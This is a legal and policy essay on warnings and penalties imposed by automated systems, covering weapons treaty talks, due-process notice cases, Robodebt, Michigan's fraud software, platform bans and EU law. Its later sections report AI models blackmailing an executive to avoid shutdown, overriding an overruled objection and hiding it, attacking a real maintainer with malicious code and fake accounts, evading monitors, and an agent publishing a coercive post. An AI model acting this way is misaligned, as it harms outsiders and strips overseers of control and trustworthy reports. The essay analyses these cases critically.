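Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the same convention that covers minefields, and a group of government experts worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The definition applies even if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand, so it would cover a sentry gun set to shoot automatically at anyone who crosses a line.

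The draft calls on states to limit how long such a weapon operates, over what area, and how many times it may attack. States should be able to deactivate it in time, and should confine it to "a defined perimeter" and use it only against military objects. Read literally, the restriction to military objects would rule out a gun that fires at people for entering an area, whatever signs surround it.

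A perimeter of this kind restricts the weapon, unlike the line around a guarded yard, which restricts visitors. The draft doesn't require armies to mark the perimeter on the ground or tell civilians where it is. It relies for warnings on the existing duty to take precautions in attack, including under article 57. The minefield rules would be a better model, because people who live nearby can't keep out of a perimeter that exists only in a weapon's software.

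The experts adopted a final report on 4 September 2026, after substantial late changes. In the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia wanted each state to decide for itself what form human control should take. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the text shouldn't require constant direct human control of a weapon. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless called the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

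Those negotiations have not begun. At the convention's review conference in November, most states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Early on 21 November the delegates agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving open whether it would be binding. Because they must reach consensus, any one state can block a rule about perimeters or human approval. Until they agree on such a rule, an army must follow the same law whether it puts an automatic gun or a soldier behind a marked line.

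## Automated fines, benefit cuts and account bans: notice before the penalty takes effect

A person shot by a sentry gun can't appeal, but a fine, benefit cut or account ban can usually be delayed for a few weeks. That leaves time for procedural notice, which gives people a chance to respond before the penalty takes effect. If a thief copies a driver's number plate and speeds, a well-placed speed limit sign doesn't help the driver, who wasn't there to see it. He needs a letter stating what the camera recorded, when it did so, and how he can dispute it.

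When a driver says an automated system fined the wrong person, the agency doesn't answer his complaint by telling him he was warned. He knew the speed limit, but that doesn't show he was the one speeding.

### When the letter comes back

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state from taking anyone's property without due process of law, and American courts have a well-developed test for the notice this requires. The test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950). A New York bank had pooled 113 small trusts, worth nearly $3 million, into one fund and asked a court to approve its accounts. Approval would end the beneficiaries' right to sue the bank for mismanaging their money. State law required only a newspaper notice, and the one the bank published did not name any beneficiaries.

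In Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank (1950), the US Supreme Court accepted newspaper notice for beneficiaries whom the bank couldn't trace, but not for those whose addresses it had on file. Notice must be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances", to tell people about the case, and must leave them time to object. Justice Jackson wrote that "process which is a mere gesture is not due process". The sender has to use a method that someone who really wanted to inform them might choose.

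In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to warnings that never reached the homeowner. Gary Jones moved out of his house in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1993, when he and his wife separated. His mortgage company paid the property tax until he paid off the loan in 1997, and after that nobody paid it. In 2000 the state sent a certified letter to the house, warning that it would sell the property in two years unless he settled the debt. Nobody signed for it, and the post office returned it marked "unclaimed". The state put a notice in a newspaper, found a buyer, and sent a second letter, which also came back. It then sold the house, worth $80,000, for $21,042.15. Jones learned of the sale from his daughter after the buyer had begun proceedings to evict the occupants.

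The Court held, by five votes to three, that the state should have tried again. Chief Justice Roberts imagined an official who hands a stack of such letters to a postman and watches him drop them down a storm drain. He reasoned that anyone who wanted the owners to know would send new ones. Arkansas could have used ordinary post, which needs no signature, pinned a notice to the door, or written to "occupant". The Court did not require it to search the phone book for Jones's new address.

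Arkansas also argued, correctly, that everybody knows a state may take the house of someone who doesn't pay property tax. Jones had clear conduct notice and neglected it, and Roberts agreed that he should have been more diligent. But a person can know he is behind on a tax without knowing that a sale is coming. The law gave even a negligent owner two years to pay and keep his house, and he could use that time only if he knew about it. Lawyers in the case said that owners in Arkansas redeemed 85 per cent of such properties once they had notice, so notice usually gets the state its money too.

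The federal government objected that this rule would discourage careful methods, since a state that used ordinary post would never learn that its letter had not arrived. Roberts thought officials would keep using certified post because they often have to prove delivery. The objection has less force now, because an online system can automatically record whether anyone opened a message. What officials know about a method also matters, even when the method seems reliable. In a 1982 case about evictions from public housing, the U.S. Supreme Court found notices on apartment doors inadequate because the people posting them knew that children often tore them down.

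### Speed cameras

Speed cameras are the easiest automated penalty to defend. A fixed sign states the limit, and every driver has learned what it means. The camera measures the speed and photographs the plate, and an office writes to the registered keeper. In England the keeper must normally get that letter within 14 days of the offence, while he can still remember who was driving. The driver can then pay or go to court. The usual fine is modest, and the authorities can refund it if they were wrong.

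A common complaint, one of several in Marciano et al. (2015), is that a camera can't stop a driver and hear his explanation as a police officer can. The letter mostly resolves this complaint if somebody reads the driver's reply. A driver who was rushing a sick passenger to hospital can explain this afterwards, but he would have no such chance with one of Alexander's speed bumps.

Visible speed cameras reduce collisions where they are installed. Researchers at Imperial College London studied 771 camera sites in England and estimated that cameras cut collisions there by 30 per cent on average, according to Road Safety GB's *Speed cameras deliver ‘significant reduction in road traffic accidents’* (2017). In Montgomery County, Maryland, 95 per cent of drivers knew about the cameras. *Effects of automated speed enforcement in Montgomery County, Maryland* associates them with a 19 per cent fall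 in the likelihood that a crash would kill or incapacitate someone. But drivers also brake at a camera they know about and speed up after passing it, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Hidden Cameras Make Safer Drivers* calls the "kangaroo effect".

The best direct comparison comes from New Zealand, where the police began hiding speed cameras in one of their four regions in mid-1997 and kept them conspicuous in the other three. Keall, Povey and Frith found in *The relative effectiveness of hidden versus visible speed cameras* that speeds and crashes on the region's 100 km/h roads fell in the first year compared with the rest of the country. The improvement lasted into the second year and came to about 11 per cent fewer crashes and 19 per cent fewer casualties. The police also issued about four times as many tickets in the trial region, so it is unclear how much of the gain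 came from hiding the cameras.

Unlike the victim of the secret spring gun in *Bird v Holbrook*, a driver who passes a hidden speed camera has already seen the limit and knows that the police enforce it. He doesn't know where the cameras are, but he needs that information only if he plans to speed everywhere else. Hidden cameras can also deter speeding, as long as drivers know that some exist. In the early 2000s Britain nevertheless required police to paint their cameras yellow and keep them visible from at least 60 metres, or 100 metres on faster roads. It also banned camera signs on roads without cameras, which helps drivers trust the remaining signs.

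### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare. According to Mortgage Business, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each.

The scheme compared what people had told the benefits agency with tax office records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a figure for a longer period. So the system divided that figure evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

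Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year. She then leaves the job, returns to university and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her tax record shows A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (the rates are invented), the system calculates that she was overpaid A$425 in each fortnight she claimed, or A$5,525 in total, although she owes nothing. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the government's data for the later inquiry, explains in The Conversation that averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

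The department wrote to people before it raised a debt, asking them to go online and check their income. It defended the scheme by saying that they could correct the figures then, and that it used average income only when they supplied nothing better. On this view, a person who didn't answer had in effect accepted the average.

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that early versions of the letters left out the scheme's helpline number and didn't clearly explain what would happen to people who didn't respond. Some letters went to old addresses, and some people first heard of their debt from a private collector. The scheme also reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, so in 2016 the department could ask someone for payslips from five years earlier, perhaps from an employer that had since closed.

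A perfect letter would not have justified the scheme either. A person may fail to answer because she has moved, is ill or is frightened, so her silence is not evidence of what she earned in a particular fortnight. The department was also in a different position from a tax office, which can estimate the income of someone who files no return because the law allows it and the taxpayer has failed to report. Most of these people had reported their income every fortnight, as the rules required. The department had to establish that they owed money, but it used the letters to shift the burden of proof to them.

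Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous individual appeals while the Robodebt scheme carried on. Each ruling corrected only one person's debt, and the software kept making the same mistake in other people's cases. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

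A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, which reported in July 2023, heard from mothers whose children died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's report, which calls Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had refunded or cancelled the debts before the report, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

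### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency went further and let software accuse people of fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015 its system, MiDAS, looked for mismatches between claimants' records and their employers', and it searched claims as old as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. The federal appeals court that covers Michigan summarised the claimants' account of the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019):

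1. The software found a mismatch, sometimes because it had spread a person's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did.
2. It posted a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's online benefits account. One question was whether she had intentionally given false information.
3. If she didn't reply within ten days, or picked certain answers, the software found her guilty of fraud.
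4. She then owed the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

Many of these people had found work years before and had no reason to log in to an unemployment account. They say the agency didn't email them or mail the questionnaire to their homes. A reasonable official would have expected most of the questionnaires to go unread, and the account records could have confirmed it. This is close to watching the letters go down the storm drain, but in Michigan the unread message was also treated as evidence of fraud. The questionnaire was supposed to show what a claimant had intended, which it couldn't do if the claimant never opened it.

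An internal review of more than 20,000 findings that no human had checked put the error rate at 93 per cent. The agency then reviewed all 62,784 fraud findings from the period (involving 49,910 people) and reversed about 53,000 findings, or 85 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). Some of these people may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake, but the heavy penalty was for fraud. Jason Doss, a worker from the Detroit suburbs who kept a record of every cheque the state had taken money from, told Bridge Magazine that it was "like being robbed".

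Grant Bauserman and others sued in September 2015. The agency argued that anyone who sued more than six months after its notice of fraud was too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court disagreed and counted the six months from the day the state first took a person's money. In 2022 it held that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state settled for $20 million that October. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports the settlement's final approval and the state's admission that it had failed to have a person check the computer's conclusions.

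According to the AI Incident Database, only people whose money the state first seized on or after 9 March 2015, six months before the lawsuit, could share in the settlement. Michigan law gives people six months to notify the state of such a claim. The state enforced that deadline against people who had lost money earlier, although it had never given them timely notice.

### Strikes and bans on platforms

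Online platforms often combine both kinds of notice in a system of strikes. YouTube normally gives a creator a warning for a first breach of its rules and a strike for each later one, and it closes a channel that collects three strikes within 90 days. Each strike identifies a video and a rule, so a creator can learn what to stop doing, or appeal while she still has a channel if she thinks the software has misread her video. This is much better notice than a long document of terms that hardly anyone reads.

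Platforms skip the strikes for conduct they regard as severe. In 2022 *The New York Times* described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen groin because a nurse wanted a doctor to see it. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account, probably after an employee had looked at them. He lost his email, his photographs and, because Google was also his phone company, his number. The police investigated and decided that he had committed no crime, but the officer couldn't tell him because neither his phone nor his email worked. Google rejected his appeal. A platform can have good reason to act at once against someone it suspects of abusing children or defrauding thousands of users, but it then owes him a quick hearing and a way of reaching him that the ban doesn't cut off.

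The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, requires some of this. Platforms must state in their terms how they moderate content, including by algorithm. When they remove a post or suspend an account, they must normally give the user a statement of reasons, covering the facts, the rule, whether they used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. All but small platforms must also accept free complaints for at least six months after the decision, and can't let software alone decide them. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform.

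The statement of reasons only has to arrive by the time the restriction begins, so the Act mostly guarantees a hearing after the penalty has started. It does require platforms to warn people before suspending them for frequently posting manifestly illegal content.

The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and that platforms had reversed about 30 per cent of them, nearly 50 million. Outside dispute bodies overturned about half of the decisions in the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. These figures show that appeals are worth having, but not how often platforms are wrong, because they cover only decisions that users challenged.

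Suppose a platform bans 1,000 accounts, 50 of them by mistake. If 30 of those 50 owners and 70 rule-breakers appeal, and the reviewers get every case right, the platform reverses 30 per cent of the appealed bans, although only 5 per cent of all its bans were wrong. If 500 of the bans were mistakes and the same 30 innocent people and 70 rule-breakers appealed, the reversal rate would still be 30 per cent, and 470 innocent people would stay banned. Michigan's 85 per cent is much better evidence of how its software performed, because the agency went back over every finding.

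### Knowing that a machine decided

It helps a person who gets a penalty notice to know that software made the decision. She learns that possibly no one has looked at her case yet, so a human review might be the first. She also learns what sort of mistake to look for, since a program is more likely than an official to have merged two records or averaged a year's pay over 26 fortnights, and less likely to have disliked her manner. And because a program treats similar records the same way, she has reason to think that other people have received the same wrong letter, which makes it worth finding a lawyer or a journalist.

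To find an error in the decision, the person warned needs to know more than that a computer was involved. A Robodebt letter that told the student "we assumed you earned the same amount every fortnight" would have let her find the error quickly, whereas "we used an automated system" would have helped her very little.

The GDPR, the European data protection law, has given people rights of this kind since 2018. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which she has explicitly consented. Where the exception is contract or consent, she can still give her side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Other articles entitle her to know that such a decision is being made and to get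 "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 offers limited protection because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. The article doesn't apply unless she merely rubber-stamps the recommendation. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

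The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by covering systems that only help to make a decision. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and public benefits. Under article 26(11), an organisation that uses a listed system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them it is doing so. Article 86 gives people significantly harmed by such a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Austria's Social Ministry (2025) points out that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

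As of December 2026, neither article gives anyone much protection. In July the European Union amended the Act and postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Article 26(11), one of the postponed rules, will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

The right to an explanation in article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the European Commission's *Article 86* places it in a chapter on enforcement and remedies that the amendment left on its original timetable. But it covers only listed high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the right will have practical reach only from then. That seems correct, and the amended article 111 supports it. For high-risk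 systems already in use before that date, the Act applies only if someone significantly changes their design afterwards, though public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that leaves its old scoring system unchanged may therefore never owe its customers an explanation under article 86, and they would have to rely on the GDPR.

Robodebt might have fallen outside the AI Act. The Act's definition of an AI system is not meant to cover programs that simply carry out rules people have written, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing a year's income by 26. The GDPR's wording is broader and can cover any automated processing of personal data, however simple the arithmetic.

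## AI systems that warn a person and then act against them

Robodebt's software did one calculation and sent a letter. Newer systems, such as security robots and AI agents, can watch a person, speak to her and choose what to do next based on her answer. AI agents are programs built on language models that can send emails, run code and use websites without supervision. An owner may be tempted to say that any dispute is between the machine and the person it harmed, because the machine both gave the warning and carried it out.

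### Whose warning is it?

Meyerowitz (2019), in *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, describes a demonstration video for a patrol robot. A man in a hood and sunglasses peers through the windows of a building, and when two robots roll up, he runs away with a drone following him. Meyerowitz asks whether such a robot could lawfully injure a thief, and turns to *Katko v. Briney*. The Iowa court ruled against the Brineys because nobody may shoot a man for taking old jars, and that reasoning would apply equally if they had used a robot that could speak to him instead of a spring gun.

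A robot that tells a stranger to leave is passing on its owner's order. Suppose a yard owner's robot sees a guest photographing the house and tells him to hand over his phone or get a shock. The owner may ask her guests not to take pictures, but she has no right to their phones, so her robot can't gain that right by making the demand itself.

In 2017, an animal shelter in San Francisco sent a patrol robot around the pavements outside its building, partly to discourage homeless people from camping there. The city told the shelter to keep the robot off the pavement or face fines of up to $1,000 a day. The shelter could have cleared people from its own car park, but it had no more right than its neighbours to clear them from a public pavement.

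After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded the customer damages. If a company is responsible for its chatbot's mistakes about fares, it should also be responsible for any threats the chatbot makes.

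### Threats that nobody authorised

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which AI models managed email for a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Many models wrote to him threatening to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

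The executive had clear notice and an easy way to avoid the harm, but so did the people Goldman imagined hitting for saying something false. The company had given the model access to the mailbox to handle email. It hadn't authorised blackmail, and couldn't have, because the company had no right to blackmail the executive either.

These experiments don't show how often models would do this at work. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's researchers said they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real deployments usually offer other options. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use, according to the text reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

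Newer Claude models do much better on these tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blame the blackmail mainly on a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. They think that when Claude could act by itself, it fell back on what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations cut its misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained why resisting was right, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well.

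But a good score on the original test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after Anthropic trained it on very similar scenarios, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models from several companies overriding the people they worked for. In one simulation set in an AI lab, the project lead had heard and overruled the model's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment anyway in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. A model may well be right to object, but that doesn't give it the authority to decide the matter.

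### A machine that can see who is there

If the robot's camera recorded the child and its software labelled him "child", its owner can't say, as the owner of a tripwire can, that nothing in the yard could tell a child from a burglar. The harm is still automated because no person decided to shock him, but the robot could have called it off. The castle owner had to blow his whistle once he could see who was among the crocodiles. The robot's owner chose in advance what would make the robot stop or wait for her, and she has to defend that choice.

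The stricter standard seems to favour devices that detect less, but an owner who bought a tripwire to escape it would have to explain why she chose a device that can't recognise a child when she could have bought one that can. A manufacturer faces the same question under product law if it relied on a warning label instead of a safer design.

A robot may not detect in real use what it detected in a demonstration. In July 2016 a K5, an egg-shaped patrol robot made by the American company Knightscope, knocked down a 16-month-old boy at a Californian shopping centre and ran over his foot. He wasn't seriously hurt. The K5 carries no weapon. It records, plays messages and alerts human guards. These limits matter more than its sensors, because a robot that can miss a toddler in its path can also misjudge a toddler it has just ordered to leave.

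### The case for fixed rules

There are good reasons to prefer a machine that follows a fixed rule to one that exercises judgement. A fixed rule is predictable, so the owner can put it on a sign. It also treats everyone alike, whereas software that sorts people may make more mistakes about some groups than others. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in shops in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Staff had followed people, searched them and told them to leave.

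A robot that follows a fixed rule is also hard to manipulate with words. If a robot instead lets go of anyone who cries for help, burglars will learn to cry for help.

The owner can estimate how much this matters. Let *g* be the chance that a plea is genuine, *I* the harm of ignoring a genuine one, and *L* the loss from believing a false one. Pausing is better if

*g* × *I* > (1 − *g*) × *L*

If the lawnmower is worth £300 and the owner values an innocent person's injury at £3,000, she should have the robot pause whenever more than one plea in eleven is genuine. Burglars who know the rule will make false pleas, which lowers *g*, the share of pleas that are genuine. But pausing needn't mean letting the man go, since the robot can keep filming while it calls her. The loss from pausing for a false plea, *L*, is therefore usually much less than the price of the lawnmower.

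Manipulation is more dangerous when it makes a machine harm someone than when it makes the machine spare someone. AI agents read text written by other people, and an attacker can hide instructions in it. If strangers can persuade an AI guard to spare them, they may also be able to persuade it to attack a neighbour.

The owner can keep most of the benefits of both approaches by setting a limit on what the robot may do and letting it use judgement only to do less. Her sign can then state the worst case accurately, and a person who fools the robot gains only leniency. The robot may still be lenient to some groups more readily than to others, but no one can be treated more harshly than the limit allows, and the owner can check the recordings for a pattern of unequal treatment.

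### Can it tell who is excused?

Someone who stays after a warning may be defiant, lost, deaf or in trouble. Some of the best evidence on whether AI systems can be trusted to make such judgements comes from a security test that went wrong.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model's actions affected real people outside the exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

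Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that an error in the instructions had ruled out the intended solution. In the worst run, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. It told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

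*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the attack in simulation to find out how the model had understood its target. The researchers took the summary the model was working from just before it submitted the code, and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue with the task and, separately, asked it about the attack. With about four added facts, the model said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still attacked in every run with sixteen added facts.

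The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 30 per cent, but even 4 per cent would be alarming in a machine that can hurt people. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

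Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the model's reasoning, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured completing tasks.

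The evidence comes only from hacking exercises, and a robot in a yard may behave differently. But a robot with the same bias and the job of clearing the yard would tend to find reasons to classify a deaf man as defiant, so its owner couldn't count on its mistakes cancelling out.

An obvious safeguard is to ask the model separately, before each serious step, whether that step would harm someone innocent. This would have helped in the simulations with many added facts, but it would have been much less reliable in July, when the model had less information and often insisted that the maintainer was simulated. Software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of trouble has a related weakness. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look justified.

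They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The rates for the newer Claude models were 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

The improvement may be real, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the fall this explains. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already found a higher rate of such attacks in this model than in earlier OpenAI models.

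GPT-5.5 also never delivered malicious code, but when it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. That is less reassuring than the reasoning of the newer Claude models, which was mostly that the attack was harmful or off limits. An owner who tests a robot should therefore check why it stopped as well as whether it did. Until such systems are more reliable, a person should approve any action the owner couldn't undo.

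### Ending conversations and reporting users

AI companies already let their systems take mild measures against users. In August 2025 Anthropic let two Claude models end conversations in extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests. The model should do so only after it has repeatedly tried and failed to redirect the user, and not if the user may be about to harm themselves or someone else. The user can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

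Anthropic let its models end abusive conversations partly in case the models have a welfare of their own. It can justify the feature without settling whether they do, because a company may decline to continue a conversation with someone who is abusing its service. The measure is mild, and a mistake wastes a few minutes of the user's time.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that when users appear to be planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team of human reviewers. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

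A company can do serious harm by reporting an innocent user or by failing to report a dangerous one. Google's false accusation against the father in San Francisco led to a police investigation. In June 2025, OpenAI closed a Canadian user's account over violent content but decided that the case didn't meet its threshold for contacting the police. In February 2026, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI then said it would change its criteria.

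The danger to other people, not a published rule, justifies calling the police about a planned killing, so the call would be right even if the user had never read the rule. The most important questions are therefore how good the evidence of danger is and who assesses it. Publishing the rule still helps users to know what may happen to what they type.

An AI agent that reports people on its own initiative has neither a published rule nor a reviewer. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was winding up his company. It first helped him send investors a notice with a payout figure that the lawyer handling the distribution hadn't approved. When it found signs that he was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself, it passed facts from his files to the lawyer. Marcus told it to stop, but it later warned investors not to rely on the notice.

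Telling the lawyer is easier to defend, since she had asked to approve the figure before anyone sent it. Contacting the investors was much more presumptuous, even though the model appears to have been right about the fraud. The model could have refused to help any further, which would have needed no authority over Marcus. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, takes this line, telling Claude to treat unauthorised whistleblowing as ruled out for now because its judgement isn't yet good enough and mistakes could do serious harm.

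### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent known as MJ Rathbun used an account called crabby-rathbun to submit a small improvement to the code of matplotlib, a widely used free library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the request. The agent replied with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026) and, according to 404 Media, of "gatekeeping".

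Shambaugh had enforced a rule that the project was entitled to make. He writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code because volunteers have limited time to review it. He had also set this task aside to help beginners learn. When he closed the pull request, the agent's operator lost only the chance to contribute.

The agent had no comparable right to penalise him. Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. The agent doesn't seem to have warned him first, but a warning would only have made its conduct more like the blackmail in Anthropic's experiments.

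The agent's actions harmed Shambaugh, who estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew the article.

The agent may not have acted alone. 404 Media pointed out that people had posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 per cent that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human posed as an agent. The agent had worked continuously for 59 hours and produced long posts too quickly for a person to have written them by hand, which supports his estimate.

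### Dividing the responsibility

By the operator's own account, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent told them about comments on its work, so they had arranged in advance not to be consulted. After the attack drew complaints, the operator told the agent only to act more professionally, and it kept running for six more days. The operator could claim not to have foreseen the post, but they could have called the agent off once they knew about it, and they didn't.

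The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can fairly answer for behaviour that nobody could predict. His argument may excuse an operator from blame for a particular surprise, but it doesn't show that the operator was entitled to impose the risk of surprises on strangers. The less an operator can predict, the stronger the reason to supervise the system. Similarly, since January 2026 in California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

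Developers share responsibility for behavior their software makes easy. OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, came with a personality file that encouraged agents to have opinions and to edit the file. The operator's version also included "Don't stand down". It contained no instruction to harm anyone, so a developer can't dismiss the case as deliberate misuse. Shambaugh notes that the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

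A developer might reply that it had told operators to supervise their agents. The European Union's new rules on defective products cover software and don't let a warning make up for a defect. They could help a visitor injured by a security robot. They wouldn't help Shambaugh, because they cover physical and psychological injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a damaged reputation.

Both the developer and the operator contributed to the AISI incident. Anthropic had trained a model that reasoned its way past limits, and AISI had given it internet access and instructions that made the exercise nearly impossible to solve within the rules. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that test environments must be secure even if the model misbehaves. Similarly, a yard's owner can't rely entirely on the robot behaving well, nor can the robot's maker rely entirely on her supervision.

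The person warned bears some responsibility for the harm only if the operator had the right to set the condition and the person had a fair chance to meet it. A user who keeps abusing a chatbot until it ends the conversation has little to complain about. An intruder who ignores a robot's clear order to leave bears some responsibility for a night in a police cell, and a court might reduce his damages if the robot also hurt him. Shambaugh bears no responsibility, because closing the request was his decision.
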